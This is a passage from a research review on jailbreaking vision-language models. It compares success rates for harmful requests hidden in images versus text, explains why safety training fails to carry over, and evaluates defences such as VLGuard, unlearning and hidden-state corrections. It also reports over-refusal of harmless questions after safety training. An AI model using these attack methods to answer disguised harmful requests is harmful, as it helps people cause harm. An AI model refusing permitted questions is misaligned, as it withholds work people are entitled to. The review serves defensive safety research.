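- Riddles, whose answers supply the missing parts of the request.

Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate for the text version, then for the image version. For the first three types, a request counted as answered if any of five attempts got a full harmful answer. For riddles, it counted if any combination of riddles the researchers tried got one. The researchers compared both kinds of replacement with the same text version.

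| Model | Encoded request | Object replacement | Word replacement | Riddles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7% → 40.9% | 8.1% → 4.1% | 8.1% → 12.9% | 39.6% → 13.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% → 97.5% | 58.8% → 52.0% | 58.8% → 32.8% | 67.9% → 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1% → 14.5% | 19.0% → 45.6% | 19.0% → 48.6% | no text figure → 6.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% → 8.2% | 16.9% → 11.5% | 16.9% → 14.4% | 24.5% → 13.2% |
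| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9% → 87.4% | 39.0% → 41.1% | 39.0% → 58.1% | 62.3% → 38.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8% → 86.2% | 29.5% → 35.6% | 29.5% → 51.5% | 51.6% → 29.6% |

Encoded requests give the closest comparison between image and text, because the researchers prepared both versions in the same way and gave the models the same kind of instructions. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the image version worked for about 65 of the 159 requests and the text version for 17. On Qwen3-VL-235B, the two versions differed by one request. Among the other four models, the difference was about 8 points for Gemini 3 Flash and less than 3 for the rest.

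The image and text versions of the replacement attacks are less closely matched. The image versions used scenes, posters and book covers, while the text version used sentences, so the clues to the missing meaning differed. Results also differ between models from the same company. Word replacement worked better as text on Gemini 3 Flash, by 26 points, but better as an image on Gemini 3.1 Pro, by about 30 points. These figures need extra caution because the study's appendix counts partial answers as successes for this attack, although its main text counts only full ones.

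Riddles worked better as text on all five models with both figures, by 11 to 26 points.

The image version did better in 11 of the 23 comparisons and the text version in 12, with an average difference of less than half a point. That average depends on which attacks the researchers happened to choose, so it isn't a general measure of the effect. But if putting a harmful meaning in an image generally made models more likely to answer, we would expect the image version to have a clear advantage.

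### Five attempts help the images more

The number of attempts also affects the comparison. In Azulay and colleagues' results, averaged across the encoded requests and the two kinds of replacement, the image versions were about 1 point less successful than the text versions after one attempt, but 6 points more successful after five.

On Gemini 3 Flash, for example, the text version of the replacement attack succeeded 55.4% of the time with one attempt and 58.8% with five, so repeating a request rarely changed the outcome. With object replacement in images, success rose from 34.5% with one attempt to 52.0% with five. The researchers say that their attacks depend on the quality of the generated images, which varies, and that they took the best of several attempts partly to reduce the effect of this variation.

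Best-of-five scoring is useful for studying persistent attackers, but it is a poor measure of whether a model treats the same meaning differently in images and text, because the channel with more variable results gains more from repeated attempts. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference remains with a single attempt, where encoded requests succeeded 15.1% of the time as images and 4.4% as text.

### Some failures were misunderstandings

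A low success rate can mean that the model refused or that it misunderstood the request. Azulay and colleagues had three language models classify each response as a refusal, a misunderstanding, a partial answer or a full answer. Each response received the majority label, or the lowest score if there was no majority. All three judges agreed on 84.3% of responses. They disagreed most often over whether a response was a misunderstanding or a full answer, the distinction that matters most here. Two of the judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also among the models tested.

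For encoded requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in 95.2% of its responses to the text version but only 45.8% to the image version. Misunderstandings accounted for most of this drop, rising from 0.6% to 37.2%, while full harmful answers rose from 3.9% to 13.5%. Excluding misunderstandings, full harmful answers made up about 4% of responses to text and 21% of responses to images, so the model's difficulty with the images hid part of the gap in harmful answers.

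The results were similar on Qwen3-VL-32B, although the text and image versions of the requests had almost equal success rates. The model refused 33.0% of the time with text and 20.3% with images, but an attacker gained little from this because misunderstandings rose from 2.0% to 12.8%, offsetting most of the drop in refusals.

The same calculation gives mixed results for riddles. Misunderstandings rose on every model when the riddles were images, and the researchers attribute the images' lower success rates to this. That explanation seems right for Qwen3-VL-235B. Once we leave out the misunderstandings, the share of full harmful answers was about 55% for text and 56% for images. On Claude Haiku 4.5, it was about 35% for text and 17% for images, so misunderstanding can't account for the whole advantage of text on that model.

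These calculations are rough. A model may refuse because the message looks suspicious, so a refusal does not prove that it understood the request. The requests that a model can decode from images may also be simpler than the rest.

Azulay and colleagues suggest that image attacks could become more effective as models get better at interpreting pictures. This is plausible for requests that models currently misunderstand, but safety training can improve too. Encoded requests worked on Gemini 3 Flash 97.5% of the time as images and 89.3% as text. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, they worked 14.5% of the time as images and 15.1% as text.

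### How general is the gap?

Azulay and colleagues argue that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to harmful requests conveyed by images. One clear case is enough to show this, and the encoded requests on Claude Haiku 4.5 are good evidence. The model nearly always refused the text version but refused the image version less than half the time, and it gave more harmful answers to the image version even on a single attempt.

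The researchers also call the problem systematic and broadly reproducible, but their results support this much less well. The lay summary of *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* highlights the result for Claude Haiku 4.5 as a striking case. That result is the largest advantage for images in the comparison. For the same type of attack, four of the other five models showed differences of less than 3 points in either direction.

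Gemini 3 Flash answered 89.3% of the encoded requests when they contained no image, which suggests that the weakness is not limited to images. Mismatched generalisation predicts that safety training can fail on any form of request it did not cover. Using an image is sometimes a very effective way to make a request unfamiliar, but there are many ways to do this in text. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) also found significant weaknesses under attack, both in text alone and in text with images, although the models did well on standard benchmarks.

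The evidence suggests that putting a harmful request in an image can change how likely a model is to answer it, depending on the model and the form of the request. Without testing both versions, a developer can't assume that a model that refuses a typed request will also refuse it in an image, or that the image version will be more dangerous.

### Requests printed in an image, then and now

The idea of a general gap comes largely from older models, on which simple attacks produced large differences. In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that prints a reworded harmful request in an image and adds harmless-looking typed text asking the model to fill in the content. They tried 500 questions five times each on six open models, including versions of LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and CogVLM, and checked the responses by hand. The attack succeeded 82.5% of the time on average, compared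 with 44.8% for the original questions typed without an image.

The models in this average differed widely in how often they answered typed questions before the attack. One version of MiniGPT-4 already answered 83.4% of them, so the attack had little refusal to overcome and raised the rate only to 85.2%. A version built on Llama 2, which had much stronger safety training, went from 23.8% to 82.6%.

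Gong and colleagues also tried to find out which part of the attack mattered. They tested 50 of the questions on three models, varying where the words appeared and what the typed text asked for. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Version of the request | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| All the words of the attack, typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
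| Original question in an image, with typed text asking for an answer | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| Reworded request in an image, with no typed text | 4% | 34% | 0% |
| Full attack | 92% | 90% | 82% |

The second and last rows contain the same words, so comparing them directly tests the effect of moving some of those words into an image. Success rose by 32 points on LLaVA and 60 on MiniGPT-4. It rose even more on CogVLM, but that result is weaker evidence. Gong and colleagues noticed that CogVLM often replied to text-only questions by saying that the image contained no information, which is a misunderstanding rather than a refusal.

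However, when the image contained the original question and the typed text only asked for an answer, LLaVA and CogVLM gave fewer harmful answers than when the question was typed. The attack needed the image, the rewording and the typed instruction together. This counts against any explanation based only on whether the harmful words are in the image or the text.

The same attack is much less effective on many newer models. Gong and colleagues found that it raised success from 18% to 34% on GPT-4V and from 28% to 48% on GPT-4o. When Azulay and colleagues repeated it on their six models, again with five attempts, it succeeded on 3.8% of requests with GPT-5.2, 10.1% with both Gemini models and 11.3% with Qwen3-VL-32B. It still succeeded on 45.9% of requests with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 49.1% with Qwen3-VL-235B.

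The fall from 82.5% to 3.8% isn't a precise measure of progress, because the two studies used different requests and judged the answers differently. The original set also included three topics on which even the model with the Llama 2 backbone answered about two thirds of the typed questions. But the fall is so large that these differences are unlikely to explain all of it. The results from Li and colleagues also suggest progress, since nine of the ten recent open models they tested refused harmful words in an image more than 70% of the time when the typed text was neutral.

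A model that resists one attack using text in images can still be vulnerable to another. Azulay and colleagues also tested an attack from MM-SafetyBench that uses words in images. It succeeded 5.0% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 45.9% for the *FigStep* attack. On Qwen3-VL-32B, the MM-SafetyBench attack was more successful, at 37.7% compared with 11.3% for *FigStep*. This may be because developers trained their models against particular published attacks, but neither result shows this.

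There is less public evidence about the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how often models respond safely to forbidden requests that combine text and images. It reports that GPT-6 Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that a decline in the hate category was not statistically significant. It is unclear whether Anthropic and Google have published comparable results for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

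OpenAI's test can show whether a newer model handles these combined requests more safely than an older one. To measure a cross-modal safety gap, OpenAI would also need to send the same requests as text alone. If a model improved equally at refusing both versions, its score on the image test would rise but the gap would stay the same.

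## Why does safety training on text not fully carry over to images?

A VLM built on a safety-trained language model starts with a backbone that refuses many harmful typed requests. Image tokens pass through the same layers of that backbone as text tokens, so we might expect the refusals to cover both. Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why they often don't:

- **Distance:** image vectors lie in a region of the model's internal space that safety training on text never reached.
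- **Erosion:** training the model to use images weakens the refusals its backbone had learned.
- **Coverage:** the safety training contained too few examples in which the harm was visual.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model, but they lead to different predictions. If erosion is the problem, a VLM should be worse than its backbone at refusing harmful typed requests, even with no image attached. If the problem is the distance between image and text vectors, moving the image vectors closer should restore some refusals without new safety examples. If coverage is the problem (a case of mismatched generalisation), adding examples of visual harm should help even if the vectors don't move.

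### A gap in two dimensions

The simplest measure of the modality gap is the distance between the mean image vector and the mean text vector. Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose the captions of a harmless scene and a harmful scene have the vectors (4, 1) and (4, 3), and the matching images have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, 3). The mean text vector is (4, 2) and the mean image vector is (1, 2), so the gap is

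√((4 − 1)² + (2 − 2)²) = 3

In this example, the second number represents harm and is the same for an image and its caption. The first number depends only on whether the input was text or an image, so the gap removes no information about harm. But a model that learns to refuse from the captions alone could learn any of the rules below, where x is the first number and y is the second.

| Refuse if | Harmful caption | Harmless caption | Harmful image | Harmless image |
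|---|---|---|---|---|
| y > 2 | refuses | answers | refuses | answers |
| x + y > 6 | refuses | answers | answers | answers |
| y > x − 2 | refuses | answers | refuses | refuses |

All three rules work perfectly on text, but on images one works, one misses the harm and one refuses everything. A gap can therefore make a model's behaviour with images unpredictable, and not necessarily less cautious. This would fit the mixed results with the blank canvas.

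### Where the gap comes from

In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described the modality gap, the separation between image and text vectors in CLIP and similar models, which have one encoder for images and another for text. They found that a deep network's outputs fall within a narrow cone even before training. Two encoders with different random starting values produce different cones, so image and text vectors are separated from the start.

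Contrastive training then keeps them apart. As *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) explains, CLIP's training takes a batch of images and captions and rewards the encoders for matching each image to its own caption, and each caption to its own image. The match depends on how similar the vectors are. For one image, the probability given to the right caption is

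exp(s₁/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + …)

where s₁ is the image's similarity to the right caption, s₂ and the rest are its similarities to the wrong ones, and τ, the temperature, controls how much small differences count. Suppose there are two captions and τ is 0.1. If the similarities are 0.9 and 0.7, the right caption gets a probability of about 88%. If they are 0.3 and 0.1, it also gets 88%. Only the difference between the similarities matters, so the training gives the encoders little reason to bring images as a whole closer to text as a whole.

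Researchers still disagree about exactly what causes the modality gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports an idealised experiment that removed several proposed causes, including the separate starting cones. The gap remained at the end of training, so the paper attributes it to contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other candidates, including mismatched pairs, too little training, and bias in the information in the training pairs.

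LLaVA does not use CLIP's text encoder, so the gap that matters for refusal is the one between the projection's output and the backbone's own text vectors, not CLIP's. Developers train the projection only to help the backbone produce the right caption, which does not require image vectors to lie near text vectors. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) found that in a version of LLaVA-1.5, image vectors were more than 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors were from each other.

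### Does a larger gap make a model less safe?

*VLM-Guard* (2025) claims that the modality gap blurs the model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless queries. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, adding a blank image raised the attack success rate from 15% to 34%. The paper supports its explanation with a two-dimensional plot of this one model's internal vectors, but it does not measure the gap. Its proposed defence, which pushes harmful and harmless queries apart inside the model, removed much of the difference between requests with and without an image. This is good evidence that separating the queries helps, but it doesn't show that the modality gap had brought them together.

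Yang and colleagues measured the gap between image and text vectors by comparing their averages and spread at every layer of several LLaVA-type models. They then tested how often each model gave harmful answers to HADES prompts. Models with larger gaps tended to give harmful answers more often. The correlation was 0.71 when they measured the gap in the finished models and 0.78 when they measured it after pretraining, the stage that trains the projection.

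These correlations come from very few models. With six unrelated models, a correlation of 0.71 or stronger, positive or negative, would occur by chance about 11% of the time. Some of these models were also related. Two pairs shared a pretrained projection, so the five existing models listed in the appendix have only three different gap sizes after pretraining. The models also differed in size and training data, which could affect both safety and the gap.

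Yang and colleagues ran a better test of cause in the same paper. They retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B with a penalty on the distance between image and text vectors during pretraining, and added no safety data. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers from the backbone given only text, from ordinary LLaVA, and from LLaVA trained with the penalty.

| Test | Backbone, text only | LLaVA | LLaVA with penalty |
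|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, photographs | 26.1 | 68.3 | 52.0 |
| HADES, generated images | 26.1 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| HADES, optimised images | 26.1 | 59.1 | 48.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench, pictures | 2.6 | 31.4 | 29.8 |
| MM-SafetyBench, words in images | 2.6 | 30.4 | 25.9 |
| MM-SafetyBench, both | 2.6 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| *FigStep* | 0.5 | 59.0 | 58.8 |
| Average | 12.4 | 50.4 | 44.8 |

The penalty reduced harmful answers on most of the tests, so the gap, or something closely tied to it, probably contributes. But the improvement was only about 15% of the difference between LLaVA and its backbone. It was largest on the HADES photographs, which accompany related harmful prompts, and almost zero on *FigStep*'s printed requests. Narrowing the gap seems to have done more to stop images from disrupting this model's refusal of harmful prompts than to help it recognise harm in an image.

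The penalty worked better on other models. It cut the average for ShareGPT4V, a similar model trained on more detailed captions, from 39.5% to 30.6%, and its *FigStep* rate from 46.9% to 35.1%. On MiniGPT-4, harmful answers to HADES fell from 54.4% to 30.1%, though the retrained model could not follow the instructions in the other tests. LLaVA's average score across ten benchmarks of general ability fell only slightly, from 49.6 to 48.5.

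Even so, the size of the gap doesn't reliably predict how safe a model is. LLaVA trained with the penalty had a smaller gap than ordinary ShareGPT4V but gave harmful answers more often (44.8% vs. 39.5%). Narrowing the gap after training can also make a model worse at other tasks. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* notes that this was reported for two earlier attempts on CLIP-type models.

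Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, tried another way of bringing images closer to text. They collected about 20,500 images in seven categories, including weapons, gore, alcohol and cigarettes, and generated a caption for each. They then asked models to describe the toxic content of either the image or the caption. LLaVA-1.6 refused for about 1% of the images on average, while its backbone language model refused for 34% of the captions. When the researchers trained a model with the same backbone to give an image and its caption similar hidden states, it refused for 21% of the images.

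That is a large improvement with no visual safety examples, but the method also gives the model a retrieved text related to each image, from a collection that includes 5,000 toxic texts. The model still did better than LLaVA-1.5 without this text, so retrieval doesn't account for the whole improvement. The test is also an imperfect measure of safety, because a model that declines to describe a picture of a glass of beer has not obviously become safer.

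Distance also does not easily explain results from newer models. In the 2026 tests by Li and colleagues, natively multimodal models were no better at refusing harmful pictures than models adapted by adding a vision encoder to a finished language model. With a neutral typed question, the four native models refused 61% of harmful pictures and 89% of harmful words printed in images, compared with 68% and 87% for the six adapted models. The native models should have done better if adding the encoder were the main cause, although a "native" model may still have a separate encoder.

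Printed words and pictures also reach the backbone as image tokens. If being on the image side of the gap between text and image vectors were enough to prevent refusal, models should fail to refuse harmful requests in either form. The explanation could still hold if the vectors for printed words are closer to text vectors than those for pictures are. To check this, researchers would need to measure the gap separately for printed words and pictures.

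### Does visual training wear away refusals?

Early comparisons between VLMs and the language models they were built on (their backbones) seemed to show that safety training had clearly eroded. In *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) put 40 questions from eight prohibited areas to three VLMs and their backbones, with and without text jailbreaks. They labelled all 1,800 responses by hand. Every VLM gave harmful answers more often than its backbone. For LLaVA-1.5, the difference was 6 percentage points on plain questions and 27.5 points with jailbreaks.

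However, every question to a VLM came with an image, either blank or related to the topic. In other studies, adding a blank image was enough to make LLaVA-1.5 answer more harmful requests, so this comparison can't separate the effect of visual training from the effect of having an image in the prompt.

*How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by testing a model on text alone before and after visual training. The researchers trained Llama 2 Chat 7B, a language model with strong safety training, on LLaVA's data. They used automated classifiers to remove unsafe text and images beforehand, so that harmful examples would not explain any loss of safety. The attack success rate on typed requests rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, while the model's general language ability stayed about the same.

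This is strong evidence that visual training can weaken refusals even when the data look harmless. But the model also lost some excessive caution. Its refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful, fell from 68.0% to 19.6%. Visual training seems to have made the model more willing to answer in general, including when it should have refused.

The training data consisted almost entirely of helpful answers to ordinary questions about images. Pantazopoulos and colleagues suggest that a model can forget how to refuse, just as it can forget any other task, during further training that doesn't include refusals. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds that the model loses more of this ability when developers update a larger share of its parameters.

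To find the source of the loss, Lee and colleagues froze parts of the backbone during visual training. Freezing layers 6 to 14, which earlier research had linked to refusal, helped the model keep more of its safety than freezing other layers did. But most of the benefit was on typed requests, with only a modest improvement on requests that used images. Freezing layers can preserve refusals the backbone already has, but there is much less to preserve if those refusals never covered images.

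Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the loss of safety isn't inevitable, contrary to what Lee and colleagues claim. They compared three VLMs with their backbones on toxic captions in seven categories, and the refusal rates differed by less than 3 percentage points in all 21 comparisons. One of the three, Qwen-VL-Chat, refused between 34% and 89% of the captions, depending on the category, so a general loss of refusal would have been noticeable. It refused less than 6% of the toxic images in every category. For this model, a general loss of refusal can't explain the poor refusal of images.

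Pantazopoulos and colleagues tested the same pair of Qwen models and found that the VLM gave more harmful answers than its backbone. The tests were different, but one possible reason is that their VLM prompts always included an image. Lee and colleagues' model also started out unusually cautious and was tested on benchmarks that included requests disguised to get past refusals, which erosion may affect more than plain requests.

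Some older VLMs were not very safe even on plain text. *Text2VLM* (2025) converted text-only tests into a multimodal format and found that LLaVA and VILA models refused less often in the new format, especially for medical requests. On the other datasets, though, the models were already poor at refusing plain-text requests.

These findings are mostly about models whose developers did no safety training after adding vision. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) says most modern VLMs already include some safety tuning. In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 97.0% on typed requests. A backbone stripped of its refusals would not score that high, even on requests chosen because models tend to refuse them.

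Fine-tuning a finished model can erode its safety again. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that training a VLM on a dataset with only 10% harmful examples made its behaviour substantially worse. Tests with images revealed much more of the damage than tests with text alone.

### Adding visual harm to the safety data

If coverage is the problem, the obvious remedy is to train on harmful requests that include images. Two well-known datasets provide training data for this. VLGuard contains examples of safe responses to image and text inputs, and the larger SPA-VL contains pairs of responses with the preferable one labelled.

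Lee and colleagues added VLGuard to their Llama 2 model, either by mixing it into the visual training or using it afterwards. They compared SPA-VL with a text-only preference dataset, SafeRLHF, on a similar model built on Tulu 2. In the table, the first two columns of figures show attack success rates, and the last shows the share of harmless XSTest questions that each model refused.

| Model and safety data | Typed requests | Requests with images | Harmless questions refused |
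|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 VLM, none | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% |
| Llama 2 VLM, VLGuard mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% |
| Llama 2 VLM, VLGuard afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% |
| Tulu 2 VLM, none | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% |
| Tulu 2 VLM, SafeRLHF (text only) | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% |
| Tulu 2 VLM, SPA-VL | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% |

Mixing in VLGuard almost eliminated successful attacks with images but left typed requests nearly as effective as before. The text-only data reduced the success of typed requests by 24 points and that of requests with images by only 5. We would expect both results if a model learns to refuse mainly the kinds of input its safety data cover. The comparison with SPA-VL supports this explanation less clearly, because SPA-VL also worked better on typed requests and may simply be a stronger dataset.

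The model trained with VLGuard mixed in had an average failure rate of 3.1%, but it failed on 39.5% of the composed requests in SIUO. Its failure rates on the other two image tests were 0.4% for MM-SafetyBench and zero for FigStep. Training on images in which the harm is easy to see does not necessarily teach a model to refuse composed requests.

Using VLGuard afterwards reduced the SIUO rate to 7.2%, but the model then refused nearly three quarters of the harmless questions. That is not much worse than the original Llama 2 Chat, which refused 68.0%. After VLGuard, the model's average score on image understanding also fell from 64.3% to 42.3%. Nearly all of that drop came from one multiple-choice test, where its score fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. That is far below chance, so the model had probably started refusing or answering in the wrong format. It lost 3 to 5 points on the other two tests.

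How much visual ability a model loses in safety training depends on how developers do the training. Lee and colleagues reduced the loss by averaging the weights of two models, 40% from one given further training on VLGuard and 60% from one trained for visual conversation. The combined model was about as safe as the first and kept most of the second's visual ability.

### Can text-only unlearning protect images?

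Collecting harmful images is expensive and unpleasant, so a method that needs only text would be valuable. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing particular harmful content rather than teaching it when to refuse. They applied it to the backbone using only text and left the rest of the VLM unchanged. The VLM became much more resistant to attacks that used images. Training on both images and text brought negligible extra benefit, and the range of harms in the data mattered much more than whether it included images.

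This seriously challenges the idea that safety data must contain images. The challenge is reasonable because the backbone writes every harmful answer as text. If it has become less able to write certain instructions, it matters less how the request arrived.

But the protection is incomplete. Xu and colleagues applied text-only unlearning to a VLM with the same backbone as LLaVA-1.6. The unlearned model refused between 4% and 21% of toxic images, depending on the category, compared with under 2% for LLaVA-1.6. This test asks the model to describe what an image shows, and unlearning dangerous instructions may not help much with that. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) also found that unlearning carries over only partly between text and images, though better from text to images than the reverse.

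*Compositional Unalignment* (2026) notes that textual leakage also makes text-only defences appear to match multimodal ones.

### Learning the wording instead of the harm

Fine-tuning on images and text can have a similar problem. *Safety Mirage* (2025) found that this training can teach a VLM to associate refusal with superficial patterns in the text. If certain words appear mostly in the harmful training examples, the model can score well by refusing whenever those words appear, without using the image at all.

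*Safety Mirage* reports that changing a single word in the typed query could get past the fine-tuned models' refusals, and that the same models refused harmless queries containing certain words. These failures suggest that a low attack success rate after fine-tuning may partly reflect how closely a benchmark's wording resembles the training data. VLGuard's near-zero rates on familiar kinds of attack and much higher rate on SIUO would fit this explanation, although Lee and colleagues did not test it.

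*Safety Mirage* recommends unlearning instead, because it does not train the model to link particular inputs to refusals. Unlearning reduced attack success by up to 60.27%, the best result across several benchmarks, and reduced unnecessary refusals by more than 84.20%.

Typed wording still has a strong effect on more recent models. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of prompts with the same unsafe image and the same intent, one worded harmfully and the other innocently. In both Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B, the harmful wording moved the model's internal state much further towards refusal. Training on more safety examples with images may not change this if the typed text alone still shows whether to refuse. Developers could pair the same typed question with both harmful and harmless images, so that the model has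 to use the image to learn when to refuse.

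## Does the model miss the harm, or notice it and answer anyway?

A VLM that gives a harmful answer may have failed to detect the harm in the request, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. The answer can look the same either way, but the remedies differ. Developers need to improve how the model interprets text and images together if it missed the harm, and make it refuse more reliably when it detects harm if it didn't.

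One group of researchers has proposed that multimodal jailbreaks succeed mainly because the model misses the harm, and another that it notices the harm and answers anyway. Both groups rely on the model's hidden states, the vectors that represent each token at each layer. They look at the last token of the prompt because the model uses that token's hidden state to choose the first word of the answer. In this research, a model "recognises" harm if its hidden states differ between harmful and harmless requests, which is a much weaker claim than saying that a person recognises harm.

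### The image makes the request look safer

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, argue that adding an image moves the model's hidden state towards the region where harmless requests lie, so the model underrates the harm. They call this effect safety perception distortion.

The researchers studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, using 160 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench and 160 ordinary ones from LLaVA's training data. Each request came in three versions, with an image showing a picture, printed words or both. In the harmful requests, only the image conveyed the harm. For comparison, they made text versions by replacing each image with a caption the model had written.

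They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state to guess whether a request is harmful. In the middle layers, probes trained and tested on the text versions were right about 90% of the time, while those trained and tested on the image versions were right only about 65% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. A probe trained on text and tested on images labelled about 95% of the harmless requests as safe, but also about 70% of the harmful ones.

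To measure the shift, Zou and colleagues found the direction from the average hidden state for harmful text requests to the average for harmless ones. They then used cosine similarity to compare this direction with the change in hidden state when an image replaced its caption. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It was above 0.7 for requests the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. Adding a blank image to harmful text also moved the hidden state towards the harmless side, so some of the shift seems to come from having an image at all.

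Their correction, ShiftDC, subtracts the part of the change that lies along this direction. The hidden state then has the same position between "harmful" and "harmless" as it would with the caption, but keeps the rest of the information from the image.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShiftDC reduced the attack success rate on *FigStep* from 62.4% to 8.5%. On MM-SafetyBench requests with printed words, it reduced the average rate from 69.3% to 39.7%. That average includes five subjects, such as legal and financial advice, in which the model nearly always answered even typed questions. Across the other eight, the average fell from about 53% to 10%. The researchers counted a response as a successful attack if it contained no stock refusal phrase, so all these rates may be too high.

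ShiftDC barely affected usefulness in these tests, with LLaVA's score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, going from 30.5 to 30.4. A prompt telling the model to check the image for danger was less selective than ShiftDC. It moved both harmful and harmless requests towards the harmful side, which may explain why such prompts cause over-refusal.

### The model registers the harm but does not refuse

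Wei, Li and colleagues object that these requests can't show what went wrong. When the typed text is harmless, the image may have disrupted the model's recognition of harm, or the typed text may have contained nothing to trigger the refusals the model learned from text. They therefore studied requests whose typed text was openly harmful. Their recognise-but-fail-to-refuse hypothesis is that the model recognises the harm in such a request, but the image pushes it into a state in which it doesn't refuse.

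They sorted 7,290 harmful requests from HADES and MM-SafetyBench by whether the model refused or gave a harmful answer, and added 3,000 harmless requests from LLaVA's training data. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B, the refused, jailbroken and harmless requests formed three separate clusters, which probes classified almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers. If the image had made harmful requests look harmless to the model, we would expect the jailbroken requests to mix with the harmless ones.

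The separation between jailbroken and harmless requests is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two groups came from different sources. The harmful requests used generated pictures and printed words, while the harmless ones were ordinary examples from LLaVA's training, so a probe could do well partly by detecting a request's style. Zou and colleagues reduced this problem by adding printed words to their harmless requests too.

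The separation of jailbroken from refused requests is less surprising, because the hidden state just before "I'm sorry" has to differ from the one just before the first step of an answer. That difference alone does not show that jailbreaks involve a special state.

### Measuring the jailbreak-related shift

Wei, Li and colleagues define a jailbreak direction, d, which points from the average refused request to the average jailbroken one:

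d = (mean jailbroken state − mean refused state) / length of that difference

Dividing by the length makes d a unit vector, a vector of length 1. The jailbreak-related shift, s, is the part of the image's effect that lies along d:

s = d · (state with the image − state with the text alone)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. Suppose d is (0.6, 0.8) and adding an image changes the hidden state by (3, 1). The shift is

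s = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6

To remove it, we multiply d by 2.6, which gives (1.56, 2.08), and subtract the result from the change:

(3, 1) − (1.56, 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08)

The dot product of d with what remains is zero, so the hidden state returns to the position along d that it had without the image but keeps the rest of the image's effect.

The researchers remove the shift only if it makes up enough of the total change. In this example, the total change has a length of √10, or about 3.16, so the ratio is 2.6 / 3.16, or about 0.82, which is above their threshold of 0.2. Jailbroken requests usually had ratios above 0.3 and harmless ones below 0.1.

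Jailbroken requests had larger shifts than refused ones, both when the text was openly harmful and when only the image conveyed the harm. This result is partly built in, because the researchers chose the direction d so that jailbroken requests would lie further along it. They kept the requests used to estimate d out of their later tests of the correction, but similar requests should behave similarly.

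Comparing different pictures paired with the same typed request is more informative. HADES provides five generated pictures for each harmful prompt. Pictures with higher CLIP similarity to the prompt produced larger shifts and more jailbreaks.

### What happened when researchers removed the shift

Changing the hidden state directly is a better test of cause. The table shows attack success rates on LLaVA-1.5-7B for openly harmful requests that include both a picture and printed words.

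| Change to the hidden state | HADES | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 81.4% |
| Half the shift removed | 46.2% | 52.5% |
| All of the shift removed | 12.4% | 11.7% |
| Equal-sized change in a random direction | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Conversely, when the researchers took requests that LLaVA had refused and added the average shift from successful jailbreaks, the model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of them. With a random change of the same size, it did so for only 1.6%.

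The direction clearly affects whether LLaVA refuses. The removal also takes away no more movement along d than the image added, so the result is good evidence that images weaken the model's refusals at least partly through this component. The result doesn't depend much on which requests define the direction, since directions estimated from two other datasets gave success rates within 1.7 percentage points of the original.

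None of this shows that the model had recognised the harm. Pushing the hidden state back towards refusal could restore refusals whether the image had kept the model from recognising the harm or only from acting on it.

Wei, Li and colleagues also compared their correction with ShiftDC and an earlier method, CMRM. CMRM measures how a blank image changes the hidden state and subtracts the whole change rather than one component of it. The next table gives the results on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first two columns of figures are attack success rates, and the last two are scores on ordinary visual questions, where higher is better.

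| Correction | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | ScienceQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 81.4% | 64.0 | 1754.9 |
| CMRM | 74.5% | 48.7% | 45.2 | 679.8 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9% | 45.7% | 64.1 | 1573.0 |
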